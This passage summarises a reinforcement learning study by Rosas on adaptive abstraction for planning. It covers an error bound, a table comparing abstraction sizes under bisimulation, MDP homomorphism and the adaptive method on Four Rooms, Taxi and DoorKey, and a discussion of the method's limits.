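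Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error is how much one more round of updates would change the abstract values. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and the states that represent it. More planning helps while the learning error is the larger of the two. Once it falls to the size of the abstraction error, the method raises $\beta$ and continues from its current solution.

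Rosas tested the method on three small problems with known transitions. The table gives the size of each abstraction as a share of all state-action pairs. For the adaptive method, this is the size at the first stage where the policy became optimal, calculated from the number of bits retained.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
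| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three environments. Most of the adaptive method's saving came from merging states in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi. Rosas explains that bisimulation preserves the value of every action, while the adaptive method allows errors that don't change which action is best.

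Breaking bisimulation therefore did not harm the final policy at these sizes, but finding the sizes required checking against the optimal return. Coarser abstractions did lose value in Taxi. An agent that doesn't know the optimum would have to stop at a chosen error tolerance or computation limit, and might keep more detail than it needs.
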